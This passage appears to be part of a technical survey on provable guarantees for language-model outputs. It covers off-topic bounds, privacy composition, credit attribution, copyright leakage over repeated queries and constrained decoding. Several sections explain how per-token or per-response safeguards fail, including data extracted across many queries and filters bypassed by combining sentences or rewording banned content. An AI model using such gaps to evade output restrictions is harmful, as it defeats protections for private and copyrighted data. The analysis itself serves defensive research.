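The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented. The vacuity threshold also applies here, so with one attempt the bound is below 1 only if the guide's surprisal for y, in bits, exceeds kN. For a 100-token response with k = 6, the bound is 2^−400 if the guide's average probability per token is 2^−10, but it is vacuous if the average is 2^−5.

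Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer-science news and medical questions. For the medical test, L was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the guide was a 184-million-parameter model trained from scratch on medical question–answer pairs. They set k so that VALID rejected 10% of proper responses. In all three tests, the bound was then below 10^−10 for at least 95% of the off-topic responses in the test data.

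VALID rejects more good answers when the bound is tighter. On the medical benchmark PubMedQA, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. When Emde and colleagues required a bound of 10^−5 for every off-topic response in the test data and counted rejected answers as wrong, the score fell to 66.7%. With a bound of 10^−10, it fell to 47.7%.

Because the guide ignores the prompt, it also can't check whether an answer fits the question. "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax report, but a tax chatbot's filter would also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. They also caution that a small guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a chatbot on topic but probably can't make its advice correct.

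### Many forbidden strings

Even if each forbidden text is very unlikely, the probability of writing at least one of them can be large. Suppose a harmful answer can be worded in two ways at each of 50 places, which gives 2^50, or about 10^15, versions. If the bound for each version is 10^−10, the bounds add up to about 100,000, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives the general rule that if a model emits any particular protected string with probability at most 2^−b, it emits at least one of M such strings with probability at most M × 2^−b. The protection therefore falls by log₂ M bits.

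Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the number of forbidden texts grows exponentially with length and that nobody can describe the set precisely, so they report the largest bound over a finite set of off-topic responses rather than the sum. They estimate that a company that receives ten requests per second and accepts one off-topic response per year needs a bound of about 10^−9. That estimate is correct for a single string. For a test set of 1,000 strings, the bound on each would have to be 1,000 times smaller, and the result still would not cover rewordings outside the set.

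The ratio bounds extend to a set of texts if one knows the total probability the reference model gives that set. For a set of forbidden texts of length N, the VALID bounds add up to 2^(kN) × T × G(set), where G(set) is the guide model's total probability for the set. One could estimate G(set) by sampling from the guide, but any error in the estimate would also be multiplied by 2^(kN). With k = 1 and N = 100, this factor is about 10^30, so no feasible number of samples would be enough.

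For selection among 64 drafts, the factor is only 64. The figure of 10^−67.6 covers only the exact wording of a passage, but drawing samples from the reference model can also test for near-copies. Vijayavallabh calculates that if 19,200 drafts contain no near-copy of a given work, then with 95% confidence selection produces one in less than 1% of responses. This result applies only to the prompt used for the test. Drawing the samples takes about 0.12 hours on one A100 graphics chip, or about 11,900 hours for a catalogue of 100,000 works.

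## Token-level guarantees that fail for whole texts

Per-token caps on divergence add up to a cap for the whole response. Some other properties also carry over from individual tokens to the whole text, perhaps with a weaker constant, but others can hold perfectly at every token and fail completely for the text.

### Differential privacy adds up

Differential privacy protects the individual records in a dataset, such as the patient files that a hospital's assistant reads before it answers. A system is ε-differentially private if, for every record and every set E of outputs,

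P(output in E, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(output in E, without the record)

and the same inequality holds with the two sides swapped. A common relaxation adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. When ε and δ are small, a reader of the output learns almost nothing about whether the record was there.

*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies this to text. If removing one record changes no token's score by more than Δ, whatever the text so far, then at temperature τ each exponential in the softmax changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/τ). Their sum does too, so no token's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2Δ/τ). Multiplying this factor over T tokens gives ε ≤ 2ΔT/τ for the whole text.

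Practical systems enforce such a limit on Δ. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the usual design. The system runs many copies of a prompt, each with a different private document, combines their predictions into one token, adds that token to every copy, and repeats. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) compares each copy's scores with the scores the model gives without any private document. It caps the size of each difference at C and averages over B documents, so one document can move a score by at most C/B.

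With C = 1 and B = 100, Δ is 0.01. At temperature 1, a 500-token text then has ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000 and gives almost no protection. Vinod and colleagues use a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits averages of the probability ratio instead of its maximum. Its parameter is Δ²/(2τ²), or 0.00005, per token, which adds up to 0.025 over the text. Converting that total back to ordinary differential privacy gives a factor of about 3.3 with δ at one in a million.

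Yang and Zhu also claim that per-token values of δ add up, but their condition is too weak because it covers only single tokens. Suppose the model chooses evenly among 1,000 tokens when the record is present and evenly among 1,000 different tokens when it is absent. No token has a probability above 0.001, so the condition holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Yet seeing one sampled token is enough to tell whether the record was present. The δs add up only if the condition covers every set of tokens.

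### Noise for a reader who has seen nothing

PAC privacy, a newer definition of privacy, limits how much an output reveals on average about a secret. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) fine-tuned 128 versions of the smallest GPT-2, each on about half of a private collection of documents. They picked one version at random as the real one and treated its identity as the secret. At each step, all 128 versions vote for a token, and the system adds noise to the real version's vote, adding more when the votes vary more. If all versions agree, the token reveals nothing about which one is real, so it needs no noise.

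To measure this variation, the system must assign a probability to each version. Suppose one version votes differently from the other 127. If all versions are equally likely, the variance of the vote is about 0.008. But earlier tokens may have narrowed the candidates to the odd version and one other, each equally likely, which raises the variance to 0.25. Noise based on equal probabilities for all 128 versions would then have about 1/32 of the variance it needs. According to *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026), a system that ignores the history in this way must either accept a bound that grows with the square of the number of releases or add much more noise.

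The remedy is to update the versions' probabilities after every step and use them to set the noise. The leaks then add up linearly. With a budget of 2^−32 nats per token, someone guessing whether a document was in the training data is right at most 51.08% of the time after a million tokens, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The budget limits only what a reader can infer. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani planted test strings in the data and found a budget at which readers could not tell whether the real version had memorised a string, but the system wrote the string about as often whether or not it had.

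### Credit that is right at every token and wrong for the text

Some systems look up documents and write answers from them. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024) defines when such a system gives proper credit. Its condition, counterfactual credit attribution, requires that uncredited sources not influence the output. For each source, the distribution of responses that don't credit it must match the distribution of the system's responses when that source is removed, up to ε and δ as in differential privacy. A source that the system always credits is exempt, so a system that credits everything passes trivially. A system that never credits anything must be differentially private.

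Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, ask whether a model that meets the condition for each token also meets it for whole texts. At each step their model returns a token and possibly a credit, and the finished text credits every source credited at any step. Their counterexample has one document and two tokens, here called "red" and "blue".

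| Text so far | Next token with the document | Next token without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | red 1%, blue 99%, no credit | red 1%, blue 99% |
| red | red 50%, with credit; blue 50%, no credit | always blue |
| blue | always red, with credit | always red |

Every step meets the condition with ε = δ = 0. The document has no effect on the first token. After "red", the uncredited token is always "blue", exactly as it would be without the document. After "blue", the model always credits the document, so this step is exempt.

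For whole texts, the model with the document writes "blue red" 99% of the time and "red red" 0.5% of the time, both with credit. The remaining 0.5% of the time, it writes "red blue" without credit. Every uncredited response is therefore "red blue", while the model without the document writes "red blue" only 1% of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of 100, and the factor grows without limit as "red" becomes rarer as the first token, so no choice of ε and δ < 1 covers every such model.

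The failure comes from conditioning on an event that depends on later steps. The first token has the right distribution when it is written, but only responses that began with "red" can avoid a credit at the second step. Selecting the uncredited responses therefore changes the distribution of the first token.

Cohen and Zhang also prove a general lower bound. If the steps satisfy the condition with ε, then for any uncredited text of T tokens, the ε of the whole response is at least

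ln(product of the chances of no credit at each step along the text / overall chance of no credit) − Tε

In the example this is ln(0.5/0.005), or 4.6. If the chance of no credit at each step were the same after every prefix and all texts had the same length, the fraction would be 1 and the condition would carry over to whole texts with Tε. But a system that credits sources sensibly will credit them more often on some subjects than others. It is an open question which simple conditions on the steps would be enough.

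A weaker guarantee does survive. For δ = 0, multiplying the step conditions along a text y of T tokens gives

P(y, with the source never credited) ≤ e^(Tε) × P(y without the source)

In the example, "red blue" appears uncredited in 0.5% of responses, below the 1% rate without the document. This version counts uncredited texts as a share of all responses, so later credits cannot distort it. It would still rule out most uncredited copying, because a system without the source would almost never reproduce a long passage from it.

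### Adding credit to a finished model

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and build a wrapper that adds credits to its texts. Cohen and Zhang prove that this can be infeasible. They consider wrappers that have only query access to the model, leave the distribution of texts unchanged, and satisfy the credit condition with δ = 0. If such a wrapper also keeps the probability of a credit within one half of the lowest possible, in the worst case it needs on the order of 2^ℓ/(ℓ log ℓ) queries for texts of length ℓ, which is trillions of queries at ℓ = 50.

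The proof hides a secret string of ℓ bits in a model that otherwise writes random bits. The model biases the next bit only after this exact string, and only when the document is available. Finding the string by querying the model takes about 2^ℓ attempts. A wrapper that credits as rarely as possible credits the document with a fixed probability when the prompt is a beginning of the secret string, and never otherwise. Anyone with such a wrapper could use the credits to find the string one bit at a time, in roughly ℓ log ℓ calls. If each call needed few queries to the model, this would take far fewer than 2^ℓ queries, which is impossible.

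The example also casts doubt on the definition. Suppose ε = 0, ℓ = 50, and the document halves the probability of one particular 51-bit text, from 2^−51 to 2^−52. This text must still have a 2^−51 share of the uncredited responses, so the wrapper must credit the document in at least half of all responses, although the document has practically no effect on them. Cohen and Zhang acknowledge this problem and suggest that a positive δ might remove it. The lower bound does not apply to wrappers that can inspect the model's internals.

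### Safe answers that add up to a copy

A guarantee that holds for each response can fail over a conversation. Near-access-freeness, the copyright condition of Vyas and colleagues, requires that no response be more than 2^k times as likely as it would be under a model that never saw the protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) constructs a model that meets this condition for every prompt but still reveals its whole training set.

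The reference model in his proof only tosses fair coins. With k = 10, the served model answers the prompt "1" with the first ten bits of its training data, "11" with the next ten, and so on. Each answer has probability 1, compared with 2^−10 under the reference model, so it stays within the limit set by k. A user who sends all of these prompts gets the complete data. With a smaller k, this takes more queries but still works. With k = 0.1, the model can answer with a single bit that is right 53.6% of the time, and taking the majority of about 1,900 answers gives the correct bit with probability 99.9%.

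Unlike credit, the budgets here add up over queries. After m queries the bound on the ratio is 2^(mk), which becomes vacuous when mk reaches the length of the data in bits. The definition sets no limit on m. Vijayavallabh works out such a limit for selection among 64 drafts. If an attacker controls the selection and spreads a 50-token passage over several answers, the guarantee runs out after 38 queries, and few public services could accept that as a cap for all their users combined.

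Differentially private training avoids this count, because a user who only queries a model cannot learn more about a record than the model itself contains. Cohen uses this fact to prove a copyright guarantee, provided that no protected work is the source of more than one training item. The bound can still be weak. Suppose that ε = 5, δ = 0 and there are 200,000 protected works, and that a user would accidentally copy any given work with probability one in a billion if it were excluded from training. The guarantee then allows a copying risk of up to 3%.

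Ordinary sentences can combine in the same way. Suppose a company's assistant may not reveal anyone's salary, and a filter checks each sentence separately. "The five people on the team earn 300,000 euros in total" and "The four besides Dana earn 235,000" both pass, but together they reveal that Dana earns 65,000. Yang and Zhu warn that answers that look harmless can leak information this way. A filter that reads the whole text so far could catch the leak if it can do the subtraction. Under differential privacy, the first sentence is already a violation on its own, because the exact team total changes whenever Dana's salary does.

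### From the whole text back to the next token

A guarantee for the whole text may also mean little for a part of it. Vijayavallabh shows this with an example of selection between two drafts, which makes no text more than twice as likely as under the reference model. Each text has two tokens, each 0 or 1. Under the reference model, the first token is 1 with probability a = 10^−6. After a 1, the second token is 1 with probability b = 10^−3, and after a 0 it is always 0. The selection rule prefers 11 to 00 and 00 to 10.

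| Text | Reference | Best of two drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.999999 | 0.999999998 |
| 10 | 0.999 × 10^−6 | 10^−12 |
| 11 | 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−9 |

After a first token of 1, however, the reference writes another 1 with probability 0.001. The selection rule does so with probability 0.9995, about 1,000 times as often, because it serves 10 only if both drafts are 10.

In general, if the whole-text ratio is at most e^K, the ratio for a continuation after a prefix u is at most e^K × R(u)/P(u), where R(u) and P(u) are the probabilities that the reference and the served model write u. In the example, the served model is 500 times less likely than the reference to write the prefix 1, so the bound is 2 × 500 = 1,000. The whole-text guarantee still holds because only one response in 500 million starts with 1, but it doesn't help a monitor that has already seen the 1 and has to decide whether to stop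 the response.

An earlier draft of Vijayavallabh's paper made this mistake. It claimed that, when selection works in blocks, a limit of this kind holds after any preceding text, which would have allowed a factor of 4 in this example. A reviewer found the error, and the corrected theorem conditions only on the text up to the last block boundary. Capping the log-ratio of every token at k nats after every prefix does give the stronger guarantee. The next w tokens are then at most e^(kw) times as likely as under the reference, however unlikely the text before them.

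### A test for composition

Four checks usually settle on paper whether a per-token condition carries over to texts.

1. The condition must hold for each step given any prefix, including rare ones, and for a reader who has seen that prefix.
2. The claim about the whole text must not be restricted to responses that later tokens select, such as the uncredited ones. If it is, restate it as a share of all responses.
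3. Every text that breaks the claim must contain at least one step that breaks the condition.
4. The per-step budgets, added over the longest response and the largest number of queries, must still exclude something.

Suppose we want to show that a model recommends Emily and Jamal equally often in the reference letters it doesn't withdraw. The model first recommends each of them half the time, then withdraws 80% of Jamal's recommendations and nothing else. At each step, the tokens that don't withdraw the letter have the same distribution for both names. But the model recommends Emily in 50% of her remaining letters and Jamal in 17% of his, so the claim fails the second check. This counterexample needs only two steps, and working through every text of such a small model is a quick way to look for one before attempting a proof.

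## Blocking forbidden tokens during generation

Some guarantees carry over exactly from single tokens to whole texts. In constrained decoding, a program tracks the text generated so far and, before each sampling step, removes every token that would make a valid text impossible. Developers mostly use it for output that other software reads, such as database queries and AI agents' tool calls.

### One step of the decoder

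The developer writes a grammar, a set of rules that defines the valid texts. Software turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that reads text from left to right and keeps a state. For a date, the state is the position within the date. For nested brackets, it also includes a stack, which lists the brackets still open. For each token, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the network on the prefix to get a score for every token.
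2. It computes the mask from the automaton's state. The mask contains a token if the prefix followed by that token is the beginning of at least one valid text. It contains the end token only if the text is already valid.
3. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. The softmax then gives them probability zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.
4. It samples a token, appends it and updates the state.

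Suppose a program must answer with `{"ok":true}` or `{"ok":false}`. Both are written in JSON, a common text format for data. The table shows one run with made-up probabilities and omits tokens with negligible probability.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `Sure` 0.70, `{"` 0.24, `{` 0.06 | `{"` 0.80, `{` 0.20 |
| `{"` | `ok` 0.90, `answer` 0.10 | `ok` 1 |
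| `{"ok` | `":` 0.95, `ay` 0.05 | `":` 1 |
| `{"ok":` | `maybe` 0.50, `true` 0.30, `false` 0.15, `tr` 0.05 | `true` 0.60, `false` 0.30, `tr` 0.10 |
| `{"ok":true` | `}` 0.90, `,` 0.10 | `}` 1 |
| `{"ok":true}` | end token 0.70, `Let` 0.30 | end token 1 |

The grammar's symbols are `{`, `"ok"`, `:`, `true`, `false` and `}`, but the model's tokens don't line up with them. The token `{"` contains one whole symbol and the first character of the next, and `tr` is half a symbol. The mask can include `tr` only because the vocabulary also has tokens that spell the missing `ue`. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025), this mismatch is the main source of complexity in grammar-constrained decoders. The paper's program, GreatGramma, builds a table before generation. For each position inside a symbol and each token, the table lists the sequences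 of symbols the token could complete or begin. During generation, the decoder only looks up which of these sequences the grammar allows next.

### Why every finished text is valid

The proof shows by induction that, after every step, the text so far is the beginning of at least one valid text. The empty text is the beginning of every text, so the claim holds at the start if any valid text exists. If it holds before a step, it holds afterwards, because the mask allows only tokens that preserve it. The decoder therefore always has an allowed token to draw. It stops only when it draws the end token, which the mask allows only after a valid text, so every finished text is valid.

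Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove this for context-free grammars, which can describe nested brackets. The proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it applies even to an untrained network. It also holds for any prompt an attacker might write.

In the four-text model, a mask that bans X after B leaves Y as the only choice, so the probability of the unsafe text BX falls from 0.08 to 0. The probability of the harmless text BY rises from 0.02 to 0.1, so masking also changes the relative probabilities of valid texts. If a changed prompt makes B the most likely first token, the mask still rules out BX, but top-p sampling at 0.9 does not.

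If BY were unsafe too, no valid text would begin with B, so the mask would have to exclude B at the first step. A simpler filter that only blocks tokens completing an unsafe text would allow B and then block every token that could follow it.

### When the proof fails in practice

The proof assumes that the program computes the mask correctly. A mask that is too strict keeps finished texts valid but makes some valid texts impossible and can leave the decoder stuck. A mask that is too loose can also leave the decoder stuck, or let it return an invalid text by allowing the end token too early. Park and colleagues found bugs in existing tools, some of which blocked tokens they should have allowed. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume in their theorem that the masking software is correct, and they check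 this by testing. The program must also apply the mask before any top-k or top-p truncation, which might otherwise discard every allowed token.

The length limit is a more common problem. The induction covers texts that end with the end token, but a server may cut a response off before then. An ordinary mask guarantees that some valid completion exists, but that completion may be too long to fit within the limit. For example, a decoder can follow the grammar at every step but keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens.

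In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) tested constrained decoders on 100 requests for JSON, using three open models and a limit of 120 tokens. Five existing decoders produced valid JSON in 88% to 96% of cases, while their own decoder, SWYB, reached 100%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens did little to help the existing decoders match the required fields and types, probably because a higher limit gives a decoder no signal for when to start closing the JSON structures it has opened.

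To prevent this, the decoder computes the length of the shortest valid completion after each candidate token and allows the token only if that completion fits in the remaining budget. With nine open brackets and ten tokens left, it may not open a tenth bracket, because ten closing brackets would not fit in the nine tokens left after that. By the same induction, every text finishes within the limit, provided the shortest valid text fits at the start. If it doesn't, the decoder can report this before generating anything.

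*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that this rule is as permissive as possible, because any mask that allowed another token would let some model produce an invalid text. In the formats the paper tested, the rule affected only the last 17 to 38 tokens. The rule ensures only that the text is valid, and a decoder forced to close early may still leave out content.

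Blocking forbidden tokens is more reliable than sampling repeatedly until a valid text appears. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) studied a model, trained on 600 examples, that turns sentences into graphs. Eight unconstrained samples per input left 10.2% of inputs with no valid output, because failures clustered on the same inputs. Decoding with a length check completed every graph but took 30% to 40% longer than unconstrained greedy decoding.

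### Which constraints a mask can enforce

A mask can enforce a property if a program can use a manageable summary of the text so far to decide whether a valid completion still exists.

| Constraint | What the program keeps track of |
|---|---|
| A date, a phone number or one of several labels | Position in the pattern |
| No string from a fixed list | The longest ending of the text that could begin a listed string |
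| Nested JSON or the syntax of a programming language | Position in the grammar and the stack of open structures |
| Names declared before use | All names declared so far |
| Correct types in a program | Types of the variables, and types the unfinished expression can still reach |

The first two rows describe regular constraints, which need only a fixed number of states. The third row describes context-free constraints, which also need a stack.

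A ban on a string has to work on characters, because a model can spell the same string with different tokens. To ban "cat", the decoder must remove every token that would make the text contain "cat". This includes any token that contains "cat" and, when the text ends in "ca", any token that starts with "t". The ban also blocks "education", but it does not block "c-a-t". Similarly, banning a password does not stop the model from writing it backwards.

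Enforcing correct names is harder than matching brackets, because no context-free grammar can express the rule that every name must have been declared earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore rebuild part of the grammar during generation. When the model declares a variable, their method adds its name to the list of allowed names. In one example with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at a position that required the name of a declared memory buffer, and the model invented a name. The rebuilt grammar allowed only the declared buffers. In a test on database queries where the model could write any column name, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist. Using the list of real columns in the mask made such errors impossible, though the model could still choose the wrong column.

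An unfinished expression may appear to have a type error that later tokens can fix. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `1 + myString`, which adds a number to text and may be an error as it stands, but is fine if continued as `1 + myString.length`. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) handles this with automata in which every reachable state can still lead to a correctly typed program. Such an automaton may cover only part of the language, in which case the output is still well typed but some correct programs can't be generated.

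### Why some properties are out of reach

No grammar can define truth, intent or harm, so a mask can force a medical answer to contain a dose in milligrams but can't ensure that the dose is right. Banning words doesn't block a meaning either. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only other words, such as "Good" or "Disappointing". The share of correct labels fell by only 6 to 9 percentage points, for example from 94.6% to 85.8% for Qwen3.5-4B. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as promising for content filtering, because the models can still give the answer without the banned words. But if the banned words expressed a harmful message, the same result would mean that the models could still convey it.

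A mask cannot always enforce a property exactly, even if the property is precise. Nagy and colleagues note that the existence of a valid completion can be undecidable even when every finished text is easy to check. For example, suppose a valid text consists of a computer program followed by a number n, and the program must stop within n steps. Anyone can check a finished text by running the program for n steps. But once the model has written only the program, a valid completion exists only if the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

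A length limit makes the question decidable, because it leaves only finitely many completions. But if the checker is a trained classifier with no structure to exploit, computing the mask may require running the classifier on every completion, and there are far too many to check.

Nagy and colleagues let developers supply approximate rules that discard groups of completions. In their example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the decoder rejects "+", because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It allows another "2", because "1+221" is a valid answer. If the rules keep a group with no valid completions, the decoder may reach a dead end and have to backtrack. If they discard valid completions, the output is still valid, but the decoder can no longer produce some good texts.

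### Speed

A naive decoder would test every token in the vocabulary at every step. In 2025, Park and colleagues reported that existing tools took either more than a second per token or more than half an hour to prepare a grammar. Their tool, GreatGramma, took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token and prepared grammars 17.7 times faster on average than comparable tools.

The engine XGrammar gains speed by sorting tokens in advance. For each position in the grammar, it stores which tokens are always allowed, which are never allowed, and which depend on the surrounding structure, so it only has to check the last group during generation. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this to AI agents, where each request may come with hundreds of tools and therefore a new grammar. The new engine reuses stored masks for parts that different grammars share, computes others only when generation reaches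 them, and does much of this work while the network is running. It prepares grammars more than six times faster than earlier engines and adds almost nothing to the total response time.

Some masks take far longer to compute than the typical one. On a grammar for a subset of SQL, *GRID* (2026) measured a median of 72 microseconds per mask for XGrammar with one model's vocabulary, but the slowest 1% of masks took more than 25 milliseconds, about 350 times as long. Collura and colleagues found that XGrammar took up to 20 seconds per token on their own SQL grammar. Speed also depends on how the developer writes the grammar. Alpay and Senturk give two grammars that describe the same set of texts and produce identical masks. One needs constant work per token, while the work for the other grows with the square of the text's length in any engine that tracks every possible parse.

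Richer constraints take longer to enforce. Zhang and colleagues' decoder, which rebuilds its grammar as names appear, produces 10.6% to 17.8% fewer tokens per second than XGrammar. For SQL with up to three nested queries, SWYB needed 3 hours and 40 minutes of preparation, which is done once per grammar.

### Do masks damage reasoning?

Critics object that forcing a model into a format makes its answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports some of the strongest evidence, from 15,000 responses by small models. A mask that allowed only answers in a fixed format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a calendar task, models succeeded 91.5% of the time when they were asked for JSON but not forced to produce it, and 48.0% of the time under a strict mask.

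A mask can lower accuracy on a given prompt only if it bans some correct responses, as Nguyen and colleagues prove for final answers that follow a fixed piece of reasoning. This is because, at each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so no text that the mask allows becomes less likely.

Ray's figures fit this explanation. Without the mask, 61.5% of responses were valid and 49.5% were valid but wrong, so 12.0% were valid and correct. The other 7.7 points of correct answers must have been in the wrong format. With the mask, 11.0% were valid and correct, so nearly all the loss in correct answers came from those outside the format. A format that allows only the answer also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning first.

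In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of the mask separately from that of asking for a format. They tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing, with four formats. On the reasoning tasks, the six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when answering freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss or gain, 36 already showed it without the mask. The mask still seems to add a small loss, since five of the six models had an average accuracy 1.4 to 3.2 points lower with it.

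Three newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored only 29.5% on mathematics problems when a mask enforced XML, another data format, and it often wrote placeholders instead of answers. Its predecessor scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 nano's structured-output training covered mainly JSON. If the service uses ordinary masking, the inequality implies that many of the model's correct answers must have broken the grammar in some detail. For example, the XML grammar banned the signs "<" and ">" inside the text, and mathematical reasoning often needs them.

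The study by Nguyen and colleagues reaches a more favourable verdict. They compared open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with and without masks, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same. They distinguish three uses of a mask:

- **Format.** The mask enforces only the layout. On grade-school mathematics problems in JSON, a mask that also required a whole number raised Gemma2-9B from 0% to 86.7%. Without a mask, only 0.2% of its outputs counted as readable.
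- **Validity.** The mask also excludes impossible answers. In one task, the model joins the last letters of four names, so the answer must have exactly four letters. Adding this rule raised Llama3-8B from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, the model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and the mask restored the missing letter.
- **Reasoning.** The mask forces the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition problems by 6.6 points.

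The studies disagree partly because they score answers differently. Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer in the wrong format, so a mask can only help by changing the answer itself. Nguyen and colleagues count an unreadable answer as wrong, even if it is correct JSON inside a code block, so repairing the format counts as a gain. The stricter scoring is more appropriate when software has to read the output, and the looser scoring when a person does.

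All three studies support letting the model reason before a format applies. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested switching the mask on within a single response, after the reasoning, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. The guarantee then covers only the part written under the mask, which is enough for a format. A ban on a leaked password must also cover the reasoning if anyone can read it.

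## Why masking differs from conditioning on a constraint

Masking never makes a valid text less likely, but it can raise the probability of some valid texts far more than others. The resulting distribution therefore often differs from the one a developer wants, which is the model's usual distribution limited to texts that follow the rule.

### Two ways to enforce one rule

That target distribution keeps the valid texts and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

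P(y | valid) = P(y) / P(valid)

Here P(valid) is the total probability that the unmodified model gives to all valid texts. Sampling from this distribution is called conditioning on the constraint. Conditioning divides every valid text's probability by P(valid), so a valid text that was three times as likely as another valid text stays three times as likely.

Suppose texts from the four-text model must end in X. The valid texts, AX and BX, have a total probability of 0.089. A mask allows both A and B at the first step, since either can lead to a valid text, and allows only X at the second.

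| Text | Original model | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.101 |
| BX | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.899 |

The original model writes BX about nine times as often as AX, but the masked model writes AX nine times as often as BX. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the formula behind this reversal. If α is the total probability of all allowed tokens at a step, masking gives a text of T tokens the probability

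P_mask(y) = P(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T)

Both first tokens are allowed, so α₁ is 1. After A, the only allowed token has probability 0.01, so masking multiplies the probability of AX by 100. After B, the allowed token has probability 0.8, so masking multiplies the probability of BX by only 1.25. Conditioning multiplies both probabilities by 11.2. Masking therefore gives more probability than conditioning does to texts that pass through prefixes where the model would most likely have broken the rule.

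Reddy and colleagues show that, at each step, masking gives the next-token distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model's among all those that use only allowed tokens. For whole texts, however, the closest valid distribution is the conditioned one, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. In the example, the divergence from the original model is 4.17 nats for masking and 2.42 for conditioning.

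### How large the distortion gets

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion. A programmer using PyTorch 2.0 needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which this version no longer has, and 19.21% to its replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The mask allows the first token `matrix` because other functions start that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives 99.59% to `rank`, which the mask blocks, so the decoder usually writes `power` instead. The mask therefore raises the probability of `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation, from 0.20% to 57.70%.

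The distortion from masking can grow exponentially with length. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes five random bits and a rule that allows only 00000 or any string that starts with 1. Conditioning on the rule makes all 17 valid strings equally likely, but masking gives 00000 a probability of one half. With 20 bits, masking would still give the all-zero string a probability of one half, while conditioning would give it about one in 524,000.

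In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured the total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions for the open model Qwen3-8B. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid texts. For strings of balanced brackets, it was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. But without a mask, the model would write a valid bracket string only about once in ten million attempts, so the conditioned distribution describes extremely rare behaviour that probably no one would want to reproduce.

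### The missing factor

To sample from the target one token at a time, the decoder needs one more number for each candidate token. Write h(u) for the probability that the unmodified model, continuing from the prefix u, ends with a valid text. Nie and colleagues call this quantity future validity. The exact rule for the next token t is

P(t | u, valid) = P(t | u) × h(ut) / h(u)

In the four-text model, h is 0.01 after A, 0.8 after B and 0.089 at the start. Conditioning on the constraint therefore gives A as the first token with probability 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.089 = 0.101, as in the table. A mask depends only on whether h is zero or positive, so it treats A and B alike.

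Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the right next-token distribution after a prefix exactly when h is the same for every allowed token. They also prove that if the largest value of h among the allowed tokens is Γ times the smallest, the total variation distance between the masked and correct distributions at that step is at most √(½ ln Γ). Once Γ is above about 7.4, this bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it gives no information. Calculating the worst case directly gives a tighter bound, (√Γ − 1)/(√Γ + 1). In the example, Γ is 80 and this bound is 0.799, which equals the actual distance to three decimal places.

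Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which can be infeasible even for a trivial rule. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that must end in the word "love". A mask for this rule is easy to compute, but the probability that the model will end with that word depends on every possible text before it.

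### Sampling with the right odds

Several methods approach the target without computing h exactly. The versions in the table always return valid texts if they finish.

| Method | Work per text | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
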